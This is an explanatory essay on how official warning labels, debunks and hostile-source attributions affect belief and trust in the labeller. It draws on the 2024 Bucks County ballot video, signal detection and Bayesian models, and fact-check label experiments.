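# Trust costs when official bodies label information as false or hostile

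## What a warning can do to belief and trust, and how this is measured

Governments, health agencies, election offices, social media platforms, fact-checking organisations and now AI systems warn the public about information that they judge false or trace to a foreign state. The labeller (the body, person or system that issues the warning) usually wants people to stop believing a particular claim. Some people may also start to doubt true information that looks similar, and those who already distrusted the labeller may ignore the warning or trust the labeller even less. Researchers study these effects mostly through survey experiments that randomly assign who sees a warning.

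On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the US presidential election, a video spread online that appeared to show a person sorting mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up those for Donald Trump but not those for Kamala Harris. Local election officials and police debunked it within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024). The county's Board of Elections said the envelopes were "clearly not authentic materials". A day later, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, attributed the video to "Russian actors" in a joint statement (ODNI, 2024). They said they based this attribution on information available to the intelligence community and the earlier activities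 of other Russian influence actors, and they cited the local officials for the finding that the video was false.

Two voters could read that statement differently. One trusts the FBI, so she assumes the agencies hold evidence they cannot publish, concludes that Russians staged the video, and will be suspicious of the next ballot video she sees. The other thinks the FBI works against Trump, and the statement gives him little evidence to assess. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agencies did not specify where the video had circulated or which Russians had spread it. The county's district attorney was also reluctant to explain how investigators had reached their conclusion, for fear of helping the next forger. What the second voter should believe afterwards depends on how likely he thinks the agencies would be to issue the same statement about a genuine video.

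He did have other evidence available. Real Bucks County envelopes are matte and a different shade of green from those in the video, which had no return addresses. Pennsylvania law bars officials from processing mail ballots before 7 a.m. on Election Day. The county's Republican committee called the video disinformation. A voter can weigh this evidence without trusting the FBI, but the attribution to Russia depends almost entirely on the agencies' word.

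### Kinds of warning

A warning label marks a piece of content as false, disputed or of doubtful origin. *Belief in False Information* (2026), a literature review, reports that such labels lower belief in false information, but that users may come to trust flags blindly, including mistaken ones. A debunk corrects a false claim after people have come across it. A prebunk reaches them earlier and may address a single claim or a misleading technique used in many. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, describe a prebunk as having two parts, a warning that somebody may try to manipulate you and an advance refutation with a harmless example of the technique. Their prebunks were videos of under a minute about scapegoating, quoting out of context and personal attacks.

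The same statement can debunk a claim for people who have already seen it and prebunk it for people who see it later, as the county's announcement about the ballot video did. The federal agencies added a forewarning when they wrote that they expected Russia to release more such material in the weeks around the election.

A hostile-source label is a notice that content, whether true or false, comes from or serves a foreign state or other adversary. A claim can be shown to be false by checking it against the facts, for instance by comparing a filmed envelope with a real one. Proving that content is hostile requires tracing who made or spread it, and the proof often lies in account records or intelligence that readers cannot inspect.

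The ballot video was both false and hostile, but information can have one property without the other. Before the 2026 midterms, posts claimed that touchscreen machines were flipping votes from Democrats to Republicans. AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026) reports that election officials attributed the problem almost entirely to user error or screens that needed recalibrating. The officials rejected the claim of rigging and named no foreign author. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes Russian operators spreading messages about Democrats turning away from Israel and picking up narratives that already circulate among Americans. Such messages can be accurate or matters of opinion, even when Russian operators spread them. Labelling a message "Russian" therefore doesn't show that it is false, but a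 labeller who expects readers to draw that conclusion can discredit true information without calling it untrue.

Labellers also change while the content stays much the same. In October 2026 the network behind the ballot video, which researchers call Storm-1516, was posting fake videos about Senate candidates. NPR credits the attribution to Darren Linvill of Clemson University and several other research groups. X flagged the account that first posted two of the videos as possibly hiding its location, but this notice did not address whether the videos were true. CISA, which had publicly identified such videos in earlier election cycles, did not respond to questions, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Someone who distrusts federal agencies may trust a university, or the reverse, so a study has to ask about the particular labeller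 rather than "the authorities" in general.

### Four outcomes that people call backfire

When a warning disappoints, people tend to say that it backfired, but the word covers at least four different results, and each needs its own comparison group. A example with invented numbers helps distinguish these results. Suppose that, with no warning, people who trust an agency give a false claim a 40% chance of being true, and people who distrust the agency give it 60%.

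A weakened effect means that a warning moves a group in the intended direction, but less than it moves others. For example, belief in the claim might fall from 40% to 20% in the trusting group and from 60% to 55% in the distrustful group. To detect this, researchers need to compare warned and unwarned people within each group, which here shows drops of 20 and 5 points. Comparing only warned people would overstate the difference, because 20 points of the 35-point gap between the groups existed without the warning. Researchers also need to measure trust before the warning appears, because a warning that damages trust would change who counts as distrustful.

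Backfire, in the strict sense, means that a warning makes people believe the false claim more than they would have without it, as when the distrustful group goes from 60% to 65%. Early worries about this have eased. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* concludes that such effects "occur only occasionally" and advises people not to hold back corrections for fear of them. Measuring backfire requires a baseline, which can be the same people's belief before the correction or the belief of a separate group. The right group depends on the question. To test whether a fact-check spreads a claim to people who had never heard it, the comparison group must have seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* compared such a group with people who saw only the fact-check, and tested some of the latter at once and others a week later, because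 people may forget the correction while the claim still feels familiar. A comparison with people who saw the claim uncorrected shows whether the fact-check helps those the claim has already reached.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because people's answers drift even when nobody warns them. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a repeat of a 2017 experiment by Pluviano and colleagues that had found a backfire effect. The researchers questioned participants before the correction, immediately after it and a week later, and included a control group that received no correction. They also replaced single questions with sets of questions, because single-question measures are often unreliable and earlier work had linked them to apparent backfires. With these improvements, the effect did not reappear.

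Spillover is a change in belief about information that the warning did not address, usually a drop in belief in true information. Researchers can detect it only if warned and unwarned people also rate true items the warning didn't mention. Many studies leave these items out, and when people rate only false items, a general increase in doubt will look like a success. Biddlestone and colleagues had people rate manipulative and harmless posts after watching either a prebunk or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. They preregistered a separate test of whether the prebunks made people see manipulation in both kinds of post.

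A trust cost is a loss of trust in the labeller, or in institutions generally. Researchers can measure it by showing two groups the same content, warning only one of them, and then asking both about their trust. Adding a group that gets the same warning from a different labeller helps to show whether people resent the warning itself or the body that issued it. A warning can reduce belief and still reduce trust. For example, a distrustful group may lower its belief in a claim from 60% to 55% but think worse of the agency. A one-off experiment can miss the loss of trust if it appears only when the agency issues its next warning.

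### Discernment and response bias

Discernment is the difference between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call items true or false, regardless of whether they are true. Someone who calls every headline fake will identify all the fake ones but has no discernment, so the number of fakes people identify is weak evidence of discernment.

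Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives each of the two its own number. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out how to apply it to news. Let H be the share of true items that people call true, and F the share of false items that they call true. Then

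d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. The theory assumes that each item seems more or less plausible to a person, that true and false items form two overlapping bell curves along that scale, and that the person calls an item true if its plausibility passes a threshold. The measure d' is the distance between the two curves, so a higher d' means better sorting. The measure c is the position of the threshold, so a higher c means an item must seem more plausible before the person accepts it. Someone who calls 99% of true items and 1% of false items true (H = 0.99, F = 0.01) has a d' of 4.65 and a c of 0. Someone who calls 99% of both true and false items true has a d' of 0 and a c of −2.33.

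A person may have more than one threshold for accepting a claim as true. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate the overall threshold from myside bias, the tendency to accept claims more readily when they fit one's own views. The distinction matters because hostile-source labels may raise the threshold for one side's claims but not the other's. Surveys can detect this if they score the two sides' claims separately, as *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* did for pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements among 19,037 people in 19 countries.

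Many studies report discernment as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. This difference is easy to read, but it can change when only the threshold, c, has changed. A person with a d' of 1 and a c of 0 calls 69% of true items and 31% of false items true, a gap of 38 points. If a warning raises c to 1 without changing d', the shares fall to 31% and 7%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points, although she sorts true from false as well as before. For this reason, some researchers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, or 50% for someone who is guessing.

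The choice of measure can decide what a study finds. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught some of their 749 US participants the persuasion strategies common in false claims and reminded them that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. Compared with no briefing, the average gap between belief in true and false claims grew by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The AUC, which measures how well belief ratings separate true claims from false ones, rose from 76% to 80%, just passing the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1 under every briefing, so any improvement did not come from doubting everything.

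Other interventions mostly increase doubt, at least in language models. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested warnings and prebunks on three models and found that most of these interventions shifted c more than they improved sorting. On one model, several raised c by about 0.3 and changed the AUC by less than 0.005. The evidence on people is disputed. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of prebunking games that found more scepticism and no better discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes a later signal-detection analysis of 33 prebunking studies, with more than 37,000 participants, that found better discernment and no change in response bias. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but it covers prebunks, which differ from a government's label on a particular video.

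### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, unlike d' and c, takes account of how sure people are and how much of what they read is true. It is the match between people's stated confidence and how often the claims held with that confidence are true. When a well-calibrated person gives claims a 70% chance of being true, about 70% of them are. The Brier score measures error as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the item is true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every item scores 0.25.

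In a hypothetical example, a warning lowers belief in true headlines from 60% to 50% and in false headlines from 40% to 30%. To calculate the Brier score, we treat these percentages as the probability that every reader gives for a headline being true. To calculate d' and c, we treat them as the shares of headlines that readers call true.

| Measure | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
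| Belief in true headlines | 60% | 50% |
| Belief in false headlines | 40% | 30% |
| Discernment (gap) | 20 points | 20 points |
| d' | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| c | 0 | 0.26 |
| Mean Brier score, half of headlines true | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Mean Brier score, 90% of headlines true | 0.16 | 0.234 |

Readers have become more sceptical of all headlines, true and false, so their threshold for belief has shifted, while discernment is unchanged and d' has barely changed. A study that measured only false headlines would miss this and report the 10-point fall as a clear success.

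Before the warning, readers give 60% to true headlines and 40% to false ones, so they are off by 0.4 on every headline and their Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16. After it, they give 50% to true headlines and 30% to false ones, so their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09. If half the headlines are true, the score is 0.17, slightly worse than before. If 90% are true, it is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.234, close to the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. The whole increase comes from worse calibration. Every headline that readers had put at 60% was true, so they were already too cautious about true news, and the warning made them more so.

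The warning adds 0.09 to the total for each true headline and subtracts 0.07 for each false one, so it improves the score only where fewer than about 44% of headlines are true. The result of an experiment therefore depends on its mix of items. Guo and colleagues showed each participant 7 true and 13 false claims, which is reasonable for measuring discernment because discernment does not depend on the mix. With that mix, the warning in the example would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.146 and look like an improvement, but it would make the same readers' score worse in a news feed where nine items in ten are true.

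The Brier score also has limitations. A reader who ignored the content of that feed and gave every headline 90% would score 0.09, better than anyone in the example, despite being unable to tell true headlines from false ones. The score also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake is, though believing a forged ballot video may do more harm than doubting an accurate weather report. Researchers measuring a warning's effect therefore need d' and c as well as the Brier score, with items weighted to match the mix that people actually encounter.

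## Why a warning from a distrusted source could raise belief

To learn anything from the FBI's statement about the ballot video, a voter has to guess two things: how often the FBI would call a forged video false, and how often it would say the same about a genuine one. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, turns those guesses into a new belief:

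odds that the claim is false after a label = odds before the label × P(label if the claim is false) / P(label if the claim is true)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes the claim look more likely to be false, a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 makes the claim look more likely to be true.

Suppose three readers each give a claim a 40% chance of being false, or odds of 2 to 3, before an agency flags it. The first thinks the agency is careful and flags 80% of false claims but only 10% of true ones. She therefore considers a flag 8 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, which raises her odds to 16 to 3, or an 84% chance that the claim is false. The second thinks the agency is indiscriminate and flags 30% of claims whether they are true or not, so he stays at 40%. The third thinks the agency is concealing awkward truths and expects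 it to flag 20% of false claims and 50% of true ones. His ratio is 0.4, so the flag lowers his estimate to 21%.

| The reader thinks the agency is | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Chance the claim is false, after a label | Chance the claim is false, after no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 84% | 13% |
| Indiscriminate | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Concealing | 20% | 50% | 21% | 52% |

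The last reader believes the claim more after the warning than he did before it, which is backfire in the strict sense. He may be badly wrong about the agency, but he has reasoned correctly given what he thinks of it.

A warning label can make a reader believe a claim more only if he thinks the agency flags true claims more often than false ones. A reader who merely thinks the agency guesses, or flags whatever its critics post, will ignore the label. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, compare two formal models that disagree on whether listeners ever treat a source as more often wrong than right. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source makes statements as if at random, so at worst they carry no information. In Olsson and Angere's, a source can also be "anti-reliable", and listeners take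 its statements as evidence for the opposite, as a buyer might when a used-car dealer recommends one car over another.

Collins and colleagues asked 99 people to rate how convincing some claims were before and after learning who had made them. In one version a clinical nurse specialist recommended valium for a severe cough, and in another a drug addict did. Belief fell after messages from the unreliable speakers, which only the model with anti-reliable sources allows. But a drug addict has an obvious motive to praise valium, and readers may not see a motive as clearly in a health agency or an election office. The review *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022) offers only anecdotal support for the idea that warnings backfire among people who distrust official institutions.

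### What readers infer from a missing label

A reader who expects labels on most false claims is also more likely to believe a claim without one. If she thinks the agency is careful and labels four out of five false claims, her estimate of the chance that an unlabelled claim is false drops from 40% to 13%. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. An article in Nautilus points out that readers may take a missing warning as a sign that somebody has checked the item, although nobody can check everything online.

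The size of this effect depends on how much the reader thinks the agency checks. Suppose she knows that it examines only one claim in ten, but just as carefully. It then labels 8% of all false claims and 1% of all true ones. The ratio is still 8, so a label still raises her belief that a claim is false from 40% to 84%, but a missing label now lowers it only to 38%. A labeller that makes clear how little it has examined could therefore keep its warnings just as persuasive and avoid giving unlabelled claims most of the unearned credibility they would otherwise gain, provided that readers notice and believe this.

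A reader who suspects concealment draws the opposite inference. He expects the agency to leave most false claims alone, so he finds a claim without a label more doubtful, at 52%.

### Readers who are unsure about the labeller

Few people are sure how often an agency labels true claims. A reader might think the agency is equally likely to be careful, labeling 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, or concealing, labeling 20% of false claims and 50% of true ones. On average, he expects it to label 50% of false claims and 30% of true ones, so if he starts out 40% sure that a claim is false, a label raises that to 53%. His trust in the agency doesn't change, because either kind of agency would label 38% of claims that look like this one to him (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% if careful, 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50% if concealing).

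In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) model the general case. A person puts some weight, which they call trust, on a source's own account of how it works and the rest on an alternative account. Trust rises after a message only if the message was more likely under the source's account than under the alternative. A message can backfire if it supports the opposite conclusion under the alternative account and that account carries enough weight. In this example, the warning backfires once the reader gives the agency less than a 30% chance of being careful.

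His trust does change when he learns whether a labelled claim was true. A careful agency labels 10% of true claims, while a concealing one labels 50%. If the claim proves true, his estimate of the probability that the agency is careful therefore falls from 50% to 17%, which is below the 30% line. If the agency then labels another claim that he thinks is 40% likely to be false, the label lowers that figure to 32%. An experiment on false official denials in China tested how such a discovery affects trust.

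If the first claim had proved false, his probability that the agency was careful would have risen to 80%, and the next label would have taken him to 72%. A wrongful flag lowers his trust slightly more than a correct one raises it, so after one of each his trust is at 44%, below the 50% he started with. An exposed error does even more damage when an agency has a reputation for near-perfection. If he had thought that a careful agency would flag only 1% of true claims, a single wrongful flag would have cut his trust from 50% to 2%.

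Rare warnings can also arouse suspicion. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling texts all the time, the message is probably genuine. If the sibling almost always phones, a scam becomes more plausible, even though a genuine request would be equally good evidence of need in either case. Suppose the agency says it checks one claim in ten, and the unsure reader thinks a concealing agency would still flag 20% of false claims and 50% of true ones. A label is then ten times more likely to come from a concealing agency than from an honest one. When he sees a label, his trust drops from 50% to 9%, and his estimate that the claim is false falls from 40% to 27%. The same label from an agency that checks everything would have raised that estimate to 53%.

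Openness about limited checking helped with the trusting reader but would make matters worse with a distrustful one. This assumes the reader imagines a concealing agency that flags a lot. A reader could also take an unusual statement as a sign that the matter is serious. Noor and Yang allow for this in their example, where a rare text might signal an emergency. They also cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which people changed their beliefs less, on average, when a signal was rarer under both possibilities, even though it was equally strong evidence.

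### Models of rational polarization

In the table, two readers see the same label and change their beliefs in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that such splits can be rational, though psychologists long treated them as proof of irrationality. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice, who thinks Smith is playing white, concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob, who thinks Smith is playing black, concludes that Jones is.

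They state the condition with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what influences what. If people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and differ only in how probable they initially found the hypothesis, the evidence must shift all their beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions when another factor also affects the evidence and they hold different beliefs about that factor, such as who plays white in the chess game or what kind of agency applies a warning label.

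Jern and colleagues then reconsider a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their own view. Suppose that each side thinks most experts disagree with it, and that when the experts are wrong, their studies come out either way. A supporter can then dismiss the unwelcome study as the product of biased research. With the numbers Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter who starts out 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime rises to about 88%, and an opponent who starts at 20% falls to about 12%.

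They don't claim that the participants reasoned like this, only that the 1979 data can't rule it out. The result doesn't require one carefully chosen set of probabilities. When they filled in the probabilities at random in networks that allow divergence, it occurred in only 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the network and on how they drew the numbers. They also ran an experiment in which people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the theory predicts.

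Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) applied the same approach to climate change, linking support for free markets, trust in climate scientists and belief in human-caused warming. They told Australian and US participants that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Among the strongest free-market supporters in the US, acceptance of human-caused warming fell. In the fitted model, active distrust explained the fall, since someone who suspects scientists of conspiring can read their agreement as further evidence of the conspiracy. A later, larger US sample did not show the same reversal, so the model is better evidence that such a reaction can be coherent than that it is common.

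A label can also move two people's beliefs about a claim in the same direction while moving their trust in the labeller in opposite directions. Suppose two readers both give the agency a 50% chance of being careful rather than concealing. The believer gives a claim a 10% chance of being false, and the doubter gives it 90%. When the agency labels the claim false, the believer moves to 16% and the doubter to 94%. But the believer now thinks the agency has probably labelled a true claim false, so his trust in it falls to 27%, while the doubter's rises to 76%. The agency then labels a second claim false, one that both readers had given a 40% chance of being false. The doubter now puts that chance at 69% and the believer at 38%.

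Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, simulated this process. Their observers assume that an authority debunks a claim out of some mixture of concern for accuracy and bias against the side that the claim helps. After each debunk, observers revise their beliefs about the topic, the authority's concern for accuracy and its bias at the same time. In every simulation, one group began by thinking that claims of a certain kind were 80% likely to be true and the other thought 20%, but both held the same beliefs about the authority. Radkani and colleagues simulated 243 such pairs of groups with different starting beliefs, and each pair watched five debunks.

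The two groups came to agree about the topic in only a minority of runs. Debunking worked best when people were unsure about the topic and confident that the authority was accurate and impartial. When they were sure about the topic and unsure about the authority, five debunks didn't change their views of the topic but gave them opposite views of the authority. The authority then turned to a new topic, on which both groups began at 50%. After five more debunks, the median gap between the groups was about 8 percentage points, and the largest was about 30.

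An authority that seemed biased in favour of the debunked side was more persuasive, which the likelihood ratio again explains. The Bucks County Republican committee had strong reason to welcome a genuine video of someone destroying Trump ballots, so it would very rarely have called a genuine one disinformation. Its statement should therefore have counted for more with a distrustful Trump voter than the FBI's. The authority's silence also mattered. In one run, the authority debunked one claim and let four pass, and the groups converged on the view it had debunked.

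Debunking never backfired in these simulations because Radkani and colleagues let an authority's concern for accuracy fall to zero but no lower, so even the most biased authority never debunked true claims more often than false ones. In the table's terms, observers could think an authority was indiscriminate but never that it was concealing. Radkani and colleagues write that backfire would require adding observers who think the authority gains from spreading falsehoods. They have not tested the model on people. The closest test is of a related model in *What people learn from punishment*, where participants watched an authority harshly punish an act that was only somewhat wrong. Participants with more authoritarian attitudes began with a better opinion of the authority's motives, and the difference remained after the punishment.

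*Rational Polarization* sets out a limit that all of these models share. A standard Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. The careful-agency reader expects a label 38% of the time, which would raise her belief to 84%, and no label 62% of the time, which would lower it to 13%. The average is 40%, which is her current belief. So nobody can rationally expect an agency to move their belief in the same direction whatever it does. If labels make a Bayesian reader believe claims more, missing labels should make him believe them less, as they do for the reader who suspects concealment. Researchers can therefore tell that a reader isn't reacting as a Bayesian if his belief grows in both cases.

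### Rival psychological explanations

Psychologists have other explanations for why a warning might fail or backfire, and most depend less on the labeller's record. One is reactance, the urge to resist when somebody seems to be restricting your freedom, including your freedom to make up your own mind. A reader who feels pushed may accept a claim because an agency told him to reject it. If reactance is the cause, the pressure in the message matters more than the agency's reputation for accuracy. An order to disregard a video should then provoke more resistance than an explanation of how its envelopes differ from real ones, even when both come from the same office. A bossy message from a trusted agency could provoke some resistance too. A Bayesian reader would respond to the tone only if it were evidence of how often the agency is wrong.

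Familiarity works more slowly. A warning usually repeats the claim, which may still feel familiar, and so believable, after people have forgotten the correction. If so, backfire should appear only after a delay, grow with each repetition, and affect even people who trust the labeller completely. Neither reactance nor distrust gives a reason to expect this pattern over time. A label that doesn't restate the claim should avoid the problem.

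People may also be suspicious of negative statements as such. *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* (Dolan, 2024) reports two experiments by Stein and Meyersohn, each with 691 participants. In the first, people rated how likely some political and economic claims were to be true, then read a real fact-check that either confirmed or corrected one of them. They distrusted the journalist more after a correction than after a confirmation. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used articles about product claims that weren't labelled "fact-check". Participants found corrections more surprising, wanted more evidence for them and more often suspected the journalist of exploiting the issue. Conservatives were more distrustful overall, but liberals also distrusted the journalist more after a correction.

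The difference persisted when readers had already suspected that the claim was false, and when the correction had changed their minds. Neither result fits the simple Bayesian account well. On that account, a reader who thinks a claim is probably false should think better of a journalist who agrees, as the doubter did when the agency labelled the first claim. But the researchers used only claims that participants found fairly plausible, so the participants' doubts can't have been strong, and the conflict with the account is mild. Some of the distrust may also come from the suspicion of rare messages that Noor and Yang describe, since people hear fewer corrections than confirmations. Still, if negativity itself causes the distrust, a labeller will lose some trust even when its warning is correct and its audience accepts it. It should also lose less trust by saying what is true than by saying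 that a claim is false.

Motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want, is the hardest of these to distinguish from Bayesian updating. A partisan may lose trust in an agency that labels a welcome claim false because he wants the claim to be true, or simply because he already believes it. The believer in the earlier example lost almost half of his trust in the agency just because he believed the claim. To separate the two, researchers have to hold belief fixed and vary what people want to be true.

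*The Fake News Effect* (2020) separates motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating. Participants answer a question with a number that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the true answer is higher, or that it is lower, from a source that is either always truthful or always untruthful, and judge whether the source is truthful. Since each participant considers the two messages equally likely, neither gives a Bayesian any reason to trust the source more or less. The experiment found evidence that people trust the source more when they prefer its message, which is motivated reasoning. The sources were anonymous, however, so the result doesn't show how much of the hostility to a known agency comes from wishful thinking and how much from beliefs about its record.

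Studies of real corrections rarely separate partisan resistance from rational inference about the source. Berger, in the newsletter World Gone Wrong, describes a preprint by Reinero, Harris and colleagues in which fact-checks helped slightly overall but were 52% more likely to backfire when they came from a perceived political out-group. Readers may have resisted because they wanted the other side to be wrong. They may also have thought that the other side's fact-checkers would attack true claims more often than false ones, in which case it would be rational to believe a claim more after those fact-checkers attacked it. Researchers could test this by asking participants beforehand how many true and how many false claims they expect those fact-checkers to flag.

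## Fact-checkers' labels and people who distrust fact-checkers

Much of the worry about backfire goes back to an experiment with 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave them a mock Associated Press article in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some copies also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and no active programme to make them, just before the US invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them in time, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. In the rest of the sample, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it.

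This was backfire in the strict sense, measured against a proper baseline. But the sample included only 33 conservatives, so the doubling depends on a few students. A few months later, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test with a simpler article and question, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. Backfire appeared in two of their five experiments. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan objects that journalists and other researchers treated backfire as the normal response to unwelcome facts. He now considers it extremely rare.

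Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust could explain their result. They argued that conservatives who simply distrusted the media should have ignored the correction, not moved the other way. This holds for readers who think the press is indiscriminate, but not for those who think it conceals the truth. Nyhan and Reifler had no data on what their students thought of the press. In the later experiments, they attributed the articles to either the New York Times or Fox News and detected no difference in the correction's effect. With 197 students spread over four versions, they would probably have detected only a large difference.

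In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for backfire on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues where backfire would be expected, but found no correction that caused it.

A correction can seem to backfire when people's answers are merely unstable. Someone with no settled view on whether Marmite, the British yeast spread, contains meat might rate the claim 3 out of 10 today and 5 in three weeks. If she reads a correction in between, it will seem to have raised her belief. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. They asked 388 people, and then another 532, to rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. About half of each sample read corrections after their first ratings. In the first experiment,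 an average of 13% of the corrected group raised their belief in a claim by two points or more, compared with 24% of the people who read no correction.

Corrections seemed to backfire most on claims that people who saw no correction rated least consistently (the correlation between consistency and backfire was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other). Backfires were no more likely for claims that people thought important or had believed strongly, although the usual explanation, that corrections threaten people's worldviews, predicts that they would be. In an earlier review, members of the same team found that single-question measures, which tend to be less reliable, made up half of the measures in the literature but produced 81% of the reported backfires.

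These findings make backfire unlikely as a general reaction to corrections. They are weaker evidence about people who distrust the person correcting them, because a conservative who reads an unwelcome fact may still trust its source.

### Labels among the most distrustful

To measure distrust of fact-checkers, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, first tested an eight-question scale on 1,000 US social media users. One question, quoted in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), was how often people can trust professional fact-checkers "to check the news fairly". Republicans scored lower than Democrats, and Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, reasoned more analytically or had better web skills scored lower still, so ignorance of what fact-checkers do is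 unlikely to explain their distrust. According to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), they also distrusted right-leaning fact-checking organisations.

Martel and Rand then pooled 21 experiments they had run in 2021 and 2022 with 14,133 Americans. Each participant saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false, with a balance between those that favoured Democrats and those that favoured Republicans. In a given experiment, about half the participants, chosen at random, might see no labels, while the rest saw labels like Facebook's on most of the false headlines. In ten experiments people rated the headlines' accuracy, and in eleven they said how willing they would be to share them.

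| Effect of labels on false headlines | All participants | Most distrustful participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Reduction in willingness to share | 24.7% | 16.7% |

These are percentages of the level in the unlabelled group, not percentage points. If distrustful people had given a false headline a 40% chance of being true, a reduction of 12.9% would leave them at about 35%. Among distrustful people, the labels reduced belief by a little under half as much as they did on average. The evidence that distrust also weakens the effect on sharing is less firm. Martel's *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, an earlier analysis of a slightly larger sample, found no sign of it.

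The distrustful participants' move from 40% to 35% matches that of a Bayesian reader who thought a label was about 1.25 times as likely to appear on a false headline as on a true one. On the whole, they behaved as if fact-checkers were slightly better than chance at telling false headlines from true ones. The average reduction corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so even the average participant treated the labels as weak evidence.

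Some distrustful participants may still have believed the labeled claims more, even though average belief fell. If nine in ten had lowered their belief by 16.6% and the rest had raised it by 20%, the average reduction would be the same 12.9%. Rand reports no backfire even among the least trusting and those furthest to the right. This rules out a reversal in those groups as a whole, but labels could still backfire among the few who think that fact-checkers mostly attack the truth.

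### Why labels work on people who distrust the labeller

Martel and Rand suggest five reasons for the gap between what people said about fact-checkers and how they responded to the labels, but did not test these reasons against one another.

People may accept that fact-checkers are competent but object to their choice of targets, which is consistent with the Bayesian account. Suppose a Republican thinks that fact-checkers label 50% of false claims that help his party, 10% of false claims that help Democrats, and 2% of true claims on either side. He has good grounds to call them unfair. But by his estimates, they are 25 times as likely to label a claim that helps his party if it is false as if it is true, so he should take such a label seriously. A scale that measures whether people think fact-checkers are fair will count him as distrustful, though he has no reason to doubt the labels he sees.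 Similarly, people may accept that one headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general.

Participants may also overstate their distrust. Republican leaders attack fact-checkers while Democrats praise them, so a Republican may say he distrusts fact-checkers to side with his party. The scale would then measure party loyalty as well as expectations about accuracy, and some of the "most distrustful" participants would not be very distrustful.

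Concern for reputation explains sharing better than it explains belief. Sharing a story with a visible label can make people look foolish or dishonest, whatever they think of the fact-checkers. This would explain why distrust made less difference to sharing. It would explain the accuracy ratings only if participants also worried about looking gullible to the researchers.

Finally, a label may prompt people to look again at a headline and notice what is wrong with it, in which case the labeller's credibility would matter little. Researchers could test this by putting some labels on true headlines. People who look again should often decide that the headline is true, while people who defer to the label will doubt it. Martel and Rand labelled false headlines, so their results don't separate the two explanations.

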